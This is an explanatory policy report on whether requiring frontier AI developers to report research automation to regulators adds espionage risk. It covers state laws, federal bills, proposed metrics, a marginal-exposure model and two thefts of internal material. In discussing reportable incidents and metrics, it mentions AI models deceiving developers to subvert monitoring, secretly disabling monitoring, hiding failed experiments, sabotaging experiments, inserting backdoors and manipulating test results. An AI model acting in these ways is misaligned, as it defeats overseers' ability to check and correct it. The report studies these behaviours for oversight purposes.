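# Does reporting AI research progress to regulators add to espionage risk when the secrets already leak?

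## The two arguments, and how to measure what a report adds

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do part or all of the work of developing better AI systems. This work includes coming up with ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments, running them on large clusters of chips and interpreting the results. AI systems now do much of the coding and a growing share of the rest. Companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers, and several of them explicitly aim to fully automate their research. Internally deployed models, which a developer uses for its own work whether or not the public can use them too, do much of this work.

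*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives two broad reasons for wanting data on how far AI R&D has been automated. Automation could speed up progress, so that dangerous capabilities arrive before the defences against them. It could also widen what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. Outsiders can see little of either, because a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

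Proposals have followed for formal reports, meaning statements that a developer makes to a regulator or the public under a legal duty to be truthful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed US Commerce Department rule, would have required developers to report every quarter. MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, asked the bureau in a comment on the rule to add a question about how developers use AI models to speed up their own research. California and New York have since passed laws that touch on internal use of AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds that the mandatory schemes either miss such use or fail to name the indicators a company must report, and urges standardised reporting to governments and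 outside auditors. According to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October 2026 that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

A rival, meaning a competing company or a foreign state with its own AI programme, would also want to read these reports. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics and rate how sensitive each would be. They rate staff surveys about productivity as low in sensitivity, because the answers are subjective, and the share of research spending that goes on computing power as moderate. They rate the split of that computing power between training, experiments, internal use and customers as high, because it shows a competitor both the size of a developer's resources and how productive its research is. They rate all four of the metrics they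 single out as promising for governments to collect as moderate or above.

The same overlap has complicated negotiations over outside safety reviews. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI seeking control over what evaluators may publish because they fear findings could reveal trade secrets. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the material an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can be material the companies regard as crucial intellectual property, and that this leads to arguments and redactions.

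### Algorithmic insights and strategic facts

Much of the disagreement about reporting comes from treating everything inside a developer as one kind of secret. The most careful attempt to separate out one part is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or a similar quality. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. It includes insights about training (such as a model architecture or a way of cleaning data), about what happens after the main training run (such as teaching a model from human feedback) and about running the finished model cheaply or well. It excludes public general knowledge, raw datasets, computing power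 and model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model.

These insights matter because they let developers do more with every other resource. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months through better algorithms alone.

Four properties, in RAND's account, decide how easily an insight escapes:

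- **Size.** A trick that fits into a few sentences can leave in one person's memory. A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to carry off.
- **Access.** The more engineers and contractors need an insight to do their jobs, the more people can lose it, sell it or mention it.
- **Medium.** An insight may sit in source code, in a slide deck or only in a researcher's head, and each calls for a different method of theft. Many sit in all three at once.
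- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from a product's outputs or speed. Other techniques leave no trace.

RAND adds two more properties, which it says affect an insight's value to a thief but not directly how hard it is to protect. Transferability is how well the insight carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful, which depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon somebody else finds it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Participants in RAND's expert workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism, which nearly all current language models use, is an idea small enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

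The value of a stolen insight also depends on what the recipient can do with it. A thief can run a model from stolen weights at once, but needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training recipe. A thief without those could still sell the recipe.

Reports on automated AI research would mostly contain strategic facts rather than insights. A strategic fact is about what a developer is doing, how fast it is moving or what has worked, rather than how to do it. For example, it is a strategic fact that a company has moved a third of its computing power to AI agents running experiments, while the design that makes those agents good at it is an insight. RAND did not write its six properties for strategic facts, but they fit well enough to be instructive. A strategic fact is nearly always tiny, and large parts of a company's staff know it. Outsiders can often partly infer it from job adverts,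 chip orders or the timing of releases. It is useful to any rival with a budget to allocate, but it goes stale fast, sometimes within a quarter. Judging by size and access, strategic facts should leak more readily than most insights, though perhaps not in a form that anyone can act on.

The two overlap. RAND counts the discovery of scaling laws, the formulas that relate resources to a model's performance, as an insight, but such laws also appear on lists of things that developers ought to publish. MIRI went further and asked the Commerce Department to collect details of new training techniques and recent breakthroughs in training efficiency. It wanted the government to guard such "algorithmic secrets" about as closely as weapons designs. The exposure from a reporting rule therefore depends first on what developers must report, and it could differ enormously between two rules with the same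 title.

### The argument that reports expose little

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made the case for openness in an August 2026 report. The report lists five categories of information that would help governments and the public follow automated AI research: general measures of capability and the science of AI, measures of AI systems' skill at AI research, each company's own automation activities, its risk management and incidents, and the documents that set out how its models should behave. IFP argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand the metrics in the first category well. If so, publishing them would barely change the balance between companies or between the two countries.

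This is a claim about baseline leakage, meaning what a rival or foreign state would learn about a developer if no report were required. Staff change employers, researchers talk, companies publish papers, spies steal files, and competitors train models on one another's outputs (distillation). Capable rivals also run their own experiments and find the same regularities. A reader who accepts all this will think that a public table of scaling results would inform everyone outside the industry and hardly harm those inside it. IFP also points out that such openness used to be normal. OpenAI published the architecture and training recipe of GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022.

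*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics prepared for the state's governor, also takes this view. It says that a developer loses little, if any, competitive advantage by publishing what its competitors already know. For commercial information too sensitive to publish, it recommends disclosure to the government, "assuming the government can provide assurance of good information security practices."

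Some evidence of high baseline leakage comes from people who draw the opposite lesson from it. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites an assessment by the consultancy Gladstone AI that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to critical intellectual property at American developers, including model weights and architectures. Arnold concludes that the state should enforce secrecy over weights and new algorithms, because transparency rules do nothing to stop spies. He would still keep mandatory transparency for intermediate-risk models, so even on his view reports and secrecy can coexist if they cover different things.

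IFP argues that rivals already know the industry-level metrics, but it doesn't extend this argument to facts about a single company's automation, such as how its computing power divides between tasks or how often a human reviews the AI's work. For those facts, it argues that the public interest in knowing outweighs commercial sensitivity, which accepts that reporting exposes some sensitive information. IFP makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs, which it thinks may be less suited to publication, particularly where companies outside the United States lack comparable knowledge. Applying the exception requires judging what foreign companies know, and the developer holding the breakthrough may be badly placed to do that.

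IFP also advises against legal mandates for this information. It would have Congress require disclosure about risk management, incidents and the documents that govern model behaviour, but leave research metrics to voluntary publication and industry norms. A voluntary norm lets a developer drop an awkward figure without explanation, which a formal report would not allow. Anyone who cites IFP in defence of *compulsory* reports on research progress is therefore taking its argument further than IFP does.

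### The argument that a report is worth more than a leak

The opposing view does not appear in full in the industry's comments on the 2024 rule, where one might expect it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the contents of the reports "highly sensitive" and asked for confidentiality, secure storage and exemption from public records requests. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, cited recent breaches of government-held data and asked the bureau to collect as little as it could. Both organizations were concerned with the security of data held by the government, and neither organization argued in its comments that a formal report would give a rival something that leaks could not. The case below is therefore reconstructed from remarks that various people have made for other purposes.

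Of the named sources, Google comes closest to making this argument. It declined to give figures on computing power for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a scorecard of what AI companies disclose. It explained that specific numbers, alongside a model's parameter count and details of its architecture and data, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach." Arithmetic supports this worry about exact figures. For a standard language model, the number of operations used in training is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of words or word-pieces it trained on. Anyone with two of those figures can work out the third, but if the two are rumours, each off by a factor of three, the answer could be off by a factor of nine.

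A report is also more complete than gossip. An engineer who leaves knows her own team's work and perhaps a neighbouring team's, while a report covers the whole company. Even the dull entries are useful to a rival. For example, a rival who reads that a competitor's internal use of AI has stayed flat for a year can stop worrying about a breakthrough there.

Because reports are regular, a rival can compare each one with the last to see what changed. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that details about model families and computing power could alert competitors to a new training run well before the model's release. They add that a visible shift of computing power towards internal use could push other companies to speed up their own automation. A quarterly series of reports would show when such a shift happened,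 while a leak gives only a snapshot of uncertain date.

Regulators want figures they can compare across firms, and standardising those figures also helps rivals. SIIA itself asked the Commerce Department to adopt a common method for counting training computation that a group of leading developers had already agreed on. With a common method, each company could see where it stood relative to the others.

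A report can also give spies reason to believe what has already leaked. Leaks can be unreliable because companies boast to recruits and investors, former employees exaggerate what they worked on, and some leaks may be plants. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies help AI companies "track and mislead" industrial espionage campaigns, which would make every stolen document a little less trustworthy. A statement is more credible when it is *costly to falsify*, because a false one brings penalties. It amounts to official confirmation, a statement by a party in a position to know that turns a rumour into an established fact. If a developer were feeding false figures to spies while filing true ones in public, the filing would undo the deception.

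Real reports would probably fall short of this ideal. Chan and colleagues expect them to be hard to compare, because companies could define task categories differently and credit work to AI in different ways. They also note that developers would collect most of the data themselves, that outsiders would struggle to verify it, and that a company afraid of government intervention might understate its automation. If the form were vague and nobody audited the answers, the report would be closer to a press release. But a regulator has good reason to fix these problems, and each fix would also make the report more useful to anyone else who obtained it. The two arguments conflict here, because their supporters could agree about every known leak and still disagree about how good the reports will be.

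Most specialists who see the problem try to solve it by controlling who reads what. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential filing, or publication only as an industry-wide aggregate. Charnock and colleagues would publish high-level summaries, delay some items and send the rest to regulators or trusted third parties, which they think would deal with most of the risk. MIRI proposed three tiers of confidentiality. These measures reduce the chance that a rival obtains the underlying figures in full, but they don't make the figures less valuable to a rival who does.

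### Marginal exposure

Putting the two arguments on one scale takes a measure of what a report adds. Marginal exposure is the extra harm from what a rival learns through a required report, beyond baseline leakage. As a first approximation it is the product of a chance and a difference:

marginal exposure = *q* × (*V*₁ − *V*₀)

Here *q* is the chance that the report reaches the rival. *V*₁ is the expected value of the rival's decisions once it has the report, and *V*₀ is their expected value without it, when the rival has only its own research and whatever has leaked. For a public report, *q* is 1. For a confidential one, it is the chance that the rival gets it through a hack, a careless official or a successful records request. One participant in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of AI vendors filling in fact sheets for public agencies, warned of the last possibility: "what you're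 putting in could get right into your competitor's hands."

An example helps explain the difference *V*₁ − *V*₀, which is less intuitive. Suppose a rival is considering an expensive research bet, such as letting AI agents run most of its experiments. The rival gains 100 if the method works and loses 60 if it fails. If the rival's confidence that it works is *p*, the bet's expected value is 100*p* − 60(1 − *p*), or 160*p* − 60, which is positive when *p* exceeds 0.375. Below that figure, the rival declines the bet and gets nothing.

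Now suppose the rival reads a formal report from a developer that has tried the method, and learns for certain whether it works. The rival will bet only if it does, so its expected gain before opening the report is 100*p*. Subtracting its expected gain without the report gives the report's value, which is 100*p* when *p* is below the threshold and 60(1 − *p*) when *p* is above it.

| Rival's confidence *p* | Expected value without the report | Expected value with the report | What the report adds |
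|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 84 | 90 | 6 |

The report is most valuable to a rival that is undecided about making the bet. At a confidence of 0.9, the rival would have bet anyway, so the report helps only in the one case in ten where the bet would have failed. Leaks would have to push confidence above about 0.94 or below about 0.04 to reduce the report's value to a tenth of its peak. "The secrets already leak" is therefore a good argument only where leaks have made the rival nearly certain either way. Where leaks have merely got a rival interested, they can make the report more valuable than it would have been without them. For example, a rumour that raises confidence from 0.25 to 0.375 increases the report's value by half.

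The same calculation can account for the quality of the leak. Suppose the rival starts at 0.25 and has a source who is right 60 per cent of the time, whether the truth is favourable or unfavourable. A favourable word from the source raises the rival's confidence to 0.33, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.18. Neither crosses the threshold, so the rival does nothing and gains nothing from the leak. The report is still worth 25 on average, as it would be without the leak. If the source is right 90 per cent of the time, a favourable word raises confidence to 0.75 and the rival bets. The leak is then worth 18, and the report adds only 7. The two values sum to 25 in both cases, because a leak reduces a report's value only by as much as it has already improved the rival's decisions. A developer might therefore suffer a hundred leaks of the weaker kind, all repeating a single source so that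 they never add up to proof, and a report would still add as much to its exposure as if nothing had leaked.

Secrecy lowers the other factor, the chance that the report reaches the rival. If that chance is 10 per cent for a confidential filing, its marginal exposure is at most 3.75, a tenth of the 37.5 peak, and less than the 6 from publishing a fact the rival already holds at 0.9. Either a leaky subject or a secure regulator can make a report safe enough, so a reporting rule can do serious damage only if it covers well-kept secrets and the regulator is insecure.

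The example measures harm by the rival's gain, although a disclosure that sets off a race, as Charnock and colleagues fear, could hurt people outside the contest. It assumes that the report settles the question, whereas a figure rounded into broad bands would remove less of the rival's uncertainty. It also assumes that the rival can exploit the answer. RAND's point about stolen insights applies to strategic facts too, because a rival that learns a method works still has to find out how to build it. The 100 is the rival's gain after subtracting what it spends finding out. A rival short of chips might stand to gain only 20 while still risking 60. At a confidence of 0.25, the report would then be worth 5 to that rival, compared with 25 to the well-equipped one.

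We can often tell the direction of *p* and *V*₀ from a real episode, though not their precise values. The evidence is what kind of information leaked, how exact it was, whether the recipients believed it enough to spend money on it, and what remained in doubt that an official statement would have settled.

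## What California and New York require developers to report

The two US state laws on frontier AI, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE), require developers to report on catastrophic risk. The reports need to include facts about research only where they bear on that risk. People who argue about reporting and espionage tend to assume that developers must report research figures, such as how they divide their computing power or how much faster their work has become, but neither law requires such figures.

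California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York passed its own law in 2025, then rewrote it to follow California's more closely. Its governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers don't have to report anything to New York yet.

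AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define their scope in almost the same words. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained or started to train such a model and, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A company whose models all fall below the computation threshold has no duties under either statute, however capable those models are.

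The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. Faster AI research is not on the list, so a developer that doubled its research speed with AI would have to discuss the speedup only if it affected one of the listed risks.

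### What developers publish

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased model weights. Another is the risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

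Some companies' thresholds concern automated research directly. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues described one in Anthropic's framework that concerned compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model reached OpenAI's "High" level if it helped each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. A rival who reads such a threshold learns where the company has set it, but not how close the company is to reaching it. The rival learns more if the company later announces that it has passed the threshold, or introduces protections that apply only after that point.

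Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. Much of it is product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that a company keeps for its own researchers needs no transparency report. Competitors can usually test a model by the time its report appears.

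The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required frameworks and transparency reports as identical. But California requires a framework that "describes how" a developer approaches each subject, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer handles it. A New York regulator could cite "in detail" to reject a framework that California would accept.

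Both states let developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. A published framework is therefore unlikely to expose an algorithmic insight unless the developer overlooks it when redacting. A visible redaction can still be a small clue that the developer has something on that subject it considers worth hiding.

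### What developers file in confidence

The filing closest to a report on automated research is the summary of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, a large developer sends this summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. In New York, a large developer sends it to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any alternative schedule.

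Developers must file a summary of an assessment, but neither law lists what the assessment must contain or defines internal use. Very different filings could therefore comply, and the developer chooses how much detail to give, at least until a regulator objects. One developer might write a page saying that it considered whether its coding agents could escape their monitoring, judged the risk low and plans to look again next quarter. Another might explain how many agents it runs, what they work on, how long they work without human direction and how often they make serious mistakes. A rival would learn a good deal about the developer's research from the longer filing but almost nothing from the one-page filing.

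Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours of recognising one in New York. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require developers to disclose it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The standard report has four entries: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a frontier model.

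Few events in a research department would have to be reported. A foreign state could copy a developer's model weights without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt and no catastrophe followed. The category most relevant to automated research covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that hid a failed experiment probably wouldn't meet this definition, but one that secretly disabled its own monitoring might.

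Both states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, the route to disclosure that worried industry groups commenting on the 2024 federal rule. New York's exemption has a small drafting gap because it refers to internal-use reports under section 1421 of the act, while the duty to file them is in section 1422. A court would probably still apply the exemption to the summaries, since section 1422 itself provides for confidential submission, but a requester could challenge that reading.

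The two states differ more in who inside government may read the filings. California's office must restrict internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. State officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the provision that allows this does not mention internal-use summaries. New York's office may send both kinds of filing to other government bodies at its discretion. Before sharing a report, Californian officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, whereas New York's "may consider" them. The chance *q* that a filing reaches a rival is probably higher in New York because more people could handle it. It also depends on how securely the government stores filings. Both laws require precautions but set no technical standard.

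Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. They excuse reasonable statements made in good faith. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with just over $500 million in revenue, the maximum first fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think that developers have little incentive to mislead, because published frameworks give regulators a written record to hold against them later. They admit that outsiders would struggle to check a report without access to the internal models. The prohibition covers statements about risk, so it would apply to a voluntary figure for research speed only if the figure made the account of risk misleading.

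From 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, the offices must produce annual reports with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Because there are so few large developers, readers might sometimes work out which company an entry describes. New York's office can consider adding reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. It could therefore ask for figures on research automation without new legislation, so in a few years developers may have to report more than the modest amount the current law requires.

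### The federal bills

Three substantial bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a programme for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

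The FRONTIER Act is the closest of the three bills to the state laws. The original version, introduced in July, called for model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revision is the least prescriptive of the current bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent verification organisations.

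The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, has the most demanding provisions on research automation. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development and recursive self-improvement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to develop them. The center could also require a set level of human oversight and in effect prohibit fully automated research.

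To enforce such limits, officials would need a measure of capability growth or of the resources going into development. They would also have the limits themselves. A limit that a company specifies in advance is partly a forecast, so a rival who obtained it would learn roughly how fast the company expects to move, which is more useful for planning than a figure for the previous quarter. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal and external deployment. Those evaluators could learn far more than any form contains, so the exposure would depend heavily on what they remembered and whom they told. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and the facts worth protecting will have changed by then.

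### Proposals for reporting on research itself

The more detailed schemes come from researchers. Charnock and colleagues find that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is as vague as SB 53 about internal deployments, though the code calls for a description of how developers use a model to build, oversee and evaluate other models.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from monitoring daily work and four from facts about the organisation. They rate only two, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and the distribution of computing power, as highly sensitive without qualification. Scores on public benchmarks of research skill get a low sensitivity rating because companies tend to publish good scores anyway. Researcher headcount gets a moderate to high rating because a breakdown by performance could expose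 salaries and research strategy, although anyone can estimate the total from LinkedIn.

Chan and colleagues single out four metrics for governments to collect in confidence:

- **AI in high-stakes decisions.** Staff would answer a survey whenever they made a decision such as launching a training run or dividing computing power between teams. They would record whether an AI system proposed the options, whether they adopted its recommendation largely unchanged, and what oversight they exercised.
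- **Subversion incidents.** Companies would count and describe real attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors into code or manipulate test results. This would include attempts that failed, so it would cover far more than the critical incidents in the state laws.
- **Distribution of computing power.** The report would divide computation among three stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use and service to customers. Outsiders can estimate some of this from spending, but not in such detail.
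- **Capital share.** Companies would report computing costs as a percentage of everything they spend on AI research and development.

The computing breakdown would be the most useful of these to a rival, and capital share would be much harder to interpret. Suppose a company spends $6 billion a year on computing for research and $2 billion on everything else, which gives a capital share of 75 per cent. If computing costs rise to $8 billion, the share becomes 80 per cent. AI agents doing more of the work could explain this, but so could a larger training run or a one-third rise in the price of chips. A rival who saw only the percentage couldn't tell which. A regulator couldn't either, so Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics in combination, which would also help a rival who obtained the whole set.

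The sensitivity ratings mix reputational harm with competitive and security harm. A breakdown of computing power is sensitive because competitors could use it, while a record of subversion attempts is sensitive partly because it could embarrass the company and reduce confidence in its products. A developer may dislike both disclosures equally, but only competitive or security harm counts towards marginal exposure.

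Charnock and colleagues group their questions about internally deployed models into four categories. *Capabilities* covers whether internal models belong to the same family as public ones, how they score on research benchmarks, and what share of internal computation they use. *Usage* covers the tasks the models do, how long they run without human direction, and what share of training pipeline changes a human expert reviews. *Safety mitigations* includes monitoring systems and the results of attempts to defeat them. *Governance* covers prohibited uses, who has access, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

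The risks differ by category. Answers about capabilities could reveal research strategy. Usage details could reveal proprietary workflows or give competitors ideas for new uses. Descriptions of safeguards could help an attacker get past them, though a general account of how a company trains its models to behave well is much less risky. The main risk of reporting on governance is to reputation, so a company that expects to publish its findings may investigate itself less thoroughly.

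The remedies that Charnock and colleagues recommend (summaries, delays and restricted access) suit some entries better than others. A summary works well for workflows, since "we use models to write code and generate training data" reveals very little to a competitor. It works less well for computing power. Suppose a developer reports its usage only as an index that starts at 100 and reaches 180 a year later. A competitor can't tell how many chips this represents, but can still see the near-doubling that might set off a race.

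Delaying publication works well for facts that lose their value quickly. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators about a model's family first and the public a little later, so that the report wouldn't announce a training run. Restricting access protects lasting lessons better than delay does, such as the discovery that agents can safely run experiments for days.

The proposed timetable could also reveal when a developer's internal use changes significantly. It calls for a new report every 90 days, or sooner after such a change, so an early filing would be a sign that one had occurred. A regulator would need to keep the date of each report confidential, as well as its contents.

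### What a rival could act on

The table sorts the main entries by the kind of information they contain. The last column gives judgements for the case where the rival obtains the full entry and believes it.

| Kind of information | Entry | Required or proposed by | Could a rival act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | New training techniques and efficiency breakthroughs | MIRI | Yes, if it has the chips and staff to use them |
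| Method | Detailed account of how AI fits into the training pipeline | Charnock and colleagues | Yes, if the account is detailed enough to copy |
| Strategic fact | Distribution of computing power | Chan and colleagues | Yes, when setting its own research budget |
| Strategic fact | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Chan and colleagues | Yes, when deciding how far to trust its own systems |
| Strategic fact | How long models work without human direction | Charnock and colleagues | Yes, when deciding whether to invest in similar agents |
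| Strategic fact | How internal models differ from public ones | Charnock and colleagues | Yes, mainly before the next release |
| Strategic fact | Capital share of research spending | Chan and colleagues | Rarely, because a change has several possible causes |
| Strategic fact and safety practice | Share of training-pipeline changes that experts review | Charnock and colleagues | Yes, when deciding how much human checking it needs |
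| Safety practice | Published framework and risk thresholds | California and New York | Rarely |
| Safety practice | Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | California and New York | Only if the developer includes strategic facts |
| Safety practice | Critical safety incidents | California and New York | Rarely, unless the description reveals a weakness |
| Safety practice | Subversion incidents | Chan and colleagues | Sometimes, by learning where controls are weak |
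| Safety practice | Details of monitoring systems and stress tests | Charnock and colleagues | Yes, if it wants to break in or misuse the models |

No state filing requires developers to disclose their methods, and MIRI's 2024 request that they report new training techniques was unusual. Almost all of the strategic facts would be reported only under proposals that no legislature has adopted. Most of these facts concern individual companies, so IFP's argument about industry-wide metrics doesn't apply to them.

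A competitor gains little from knowing how another company monitors its AI agents, except perhaps a better way to monitor its own. But an intelligence service planning a theft could use that information to avoid detection. The added risk from reporting safety practices should therefore be measured against what an attacker already knows about the defences, which may be much less than competitors know about research.

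The expert-review figure is the hardest to classify. Charnock and colleagues include it among four disclosures they would prioritise because they consider the benefit high and the risk small. They argue that a developer could easily provide it, but a figure that is easy to prepare may still be valuable to somebody else. For example, a rival might be unsure whether to let AI agents change its training code unsupervised. If a leading developer reported that experts review only a fifth of such changes, the rival would have good reason to think the practice workable. If the developer reported that experts review every change, the rival might conclude that the agents weren't yet reliable enough. A regulator could ask for broad bands instead of an exact percentage. These would still show a large fall in human review but would give a rival less help in deciding how much checking it could safely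 drop.

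## Two thefts of internal material: OpenAI's forum and Google's files

Two thefts from American AI companies are documented well enough to test the claim that rivals already know what a report would contain. In early 2023, a hacker took details from OpenAI staff's internal messages about the company's technology. Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than a thousand internal files about the company's AI data centres. The staff messages and Ding's design documents compare very differently with a formal report.

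### The OpenAI forum

The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* reprints the New York Times report that made the first theft public in July 2024. Two people familiar with the incident told the Times that the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

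OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, and they also told the board. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency either. As far as they knew, the hacker was acting alone and had no links to another state, so they saw no threat to national security. After the Times report, a spokesperson told Jackson (2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*) that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue."

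Some employees were more worried about the breach. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who worked on keeping future AI from causing serious harm, sent the board a memo afterward arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI replied that it appreciated his concerns, that they had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

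Neither OpenAI nor the Times's sources said which details the hacker took, how many messages there were, whether anyone used them, or why the executives thought the hacker was acting alone. Even if the executives were right, the hacker could have sold the material to someone else.

The loss may not have mattered much at the time. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful if someone else had it, though it might speed up a bad actor's work later. Those models were far weaker than today's.

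The breach is also a small test of how fast news leaves an AI company. From April 2023, everyone at OpenAI could have known that a hacker had read the forum. By RAND's measures of size and access, a fact that short and that widely available should have leaked easily, but it took about 15 months to reach the press. Competitors may well have heard sooner, but the delay suggests that wide knowledge inside a company doesn't automatically become public. When the story came out, OpenAI's statement to Jackson confirmed that there had been a problem, without adding anything about what the hacker had read.

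### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Ding joined Google in May 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job gave him access to confidential material about the chips, the machines that hold them and the programs that coordinate them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

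The government's count of what he took rose as the case went on. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put it at more than 500 files, and the 2025 indictment at more than 1,000. By June 2026, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued at trial that 105 documents, about one in twelve of that total, were trade secrets.

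Those documents described how to build and run an AI supercomputer. Some covered Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it designs for AI work, including their instruction sets and the internal specifications of their main components. Others covered the machines Google builds with its own chips and with the graphics chips it buys, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card that moves data between them. In RAND's terms, the software and system designs include algorithmic insights. The chip designs are closer to hardware engineering, but they are also know-how.

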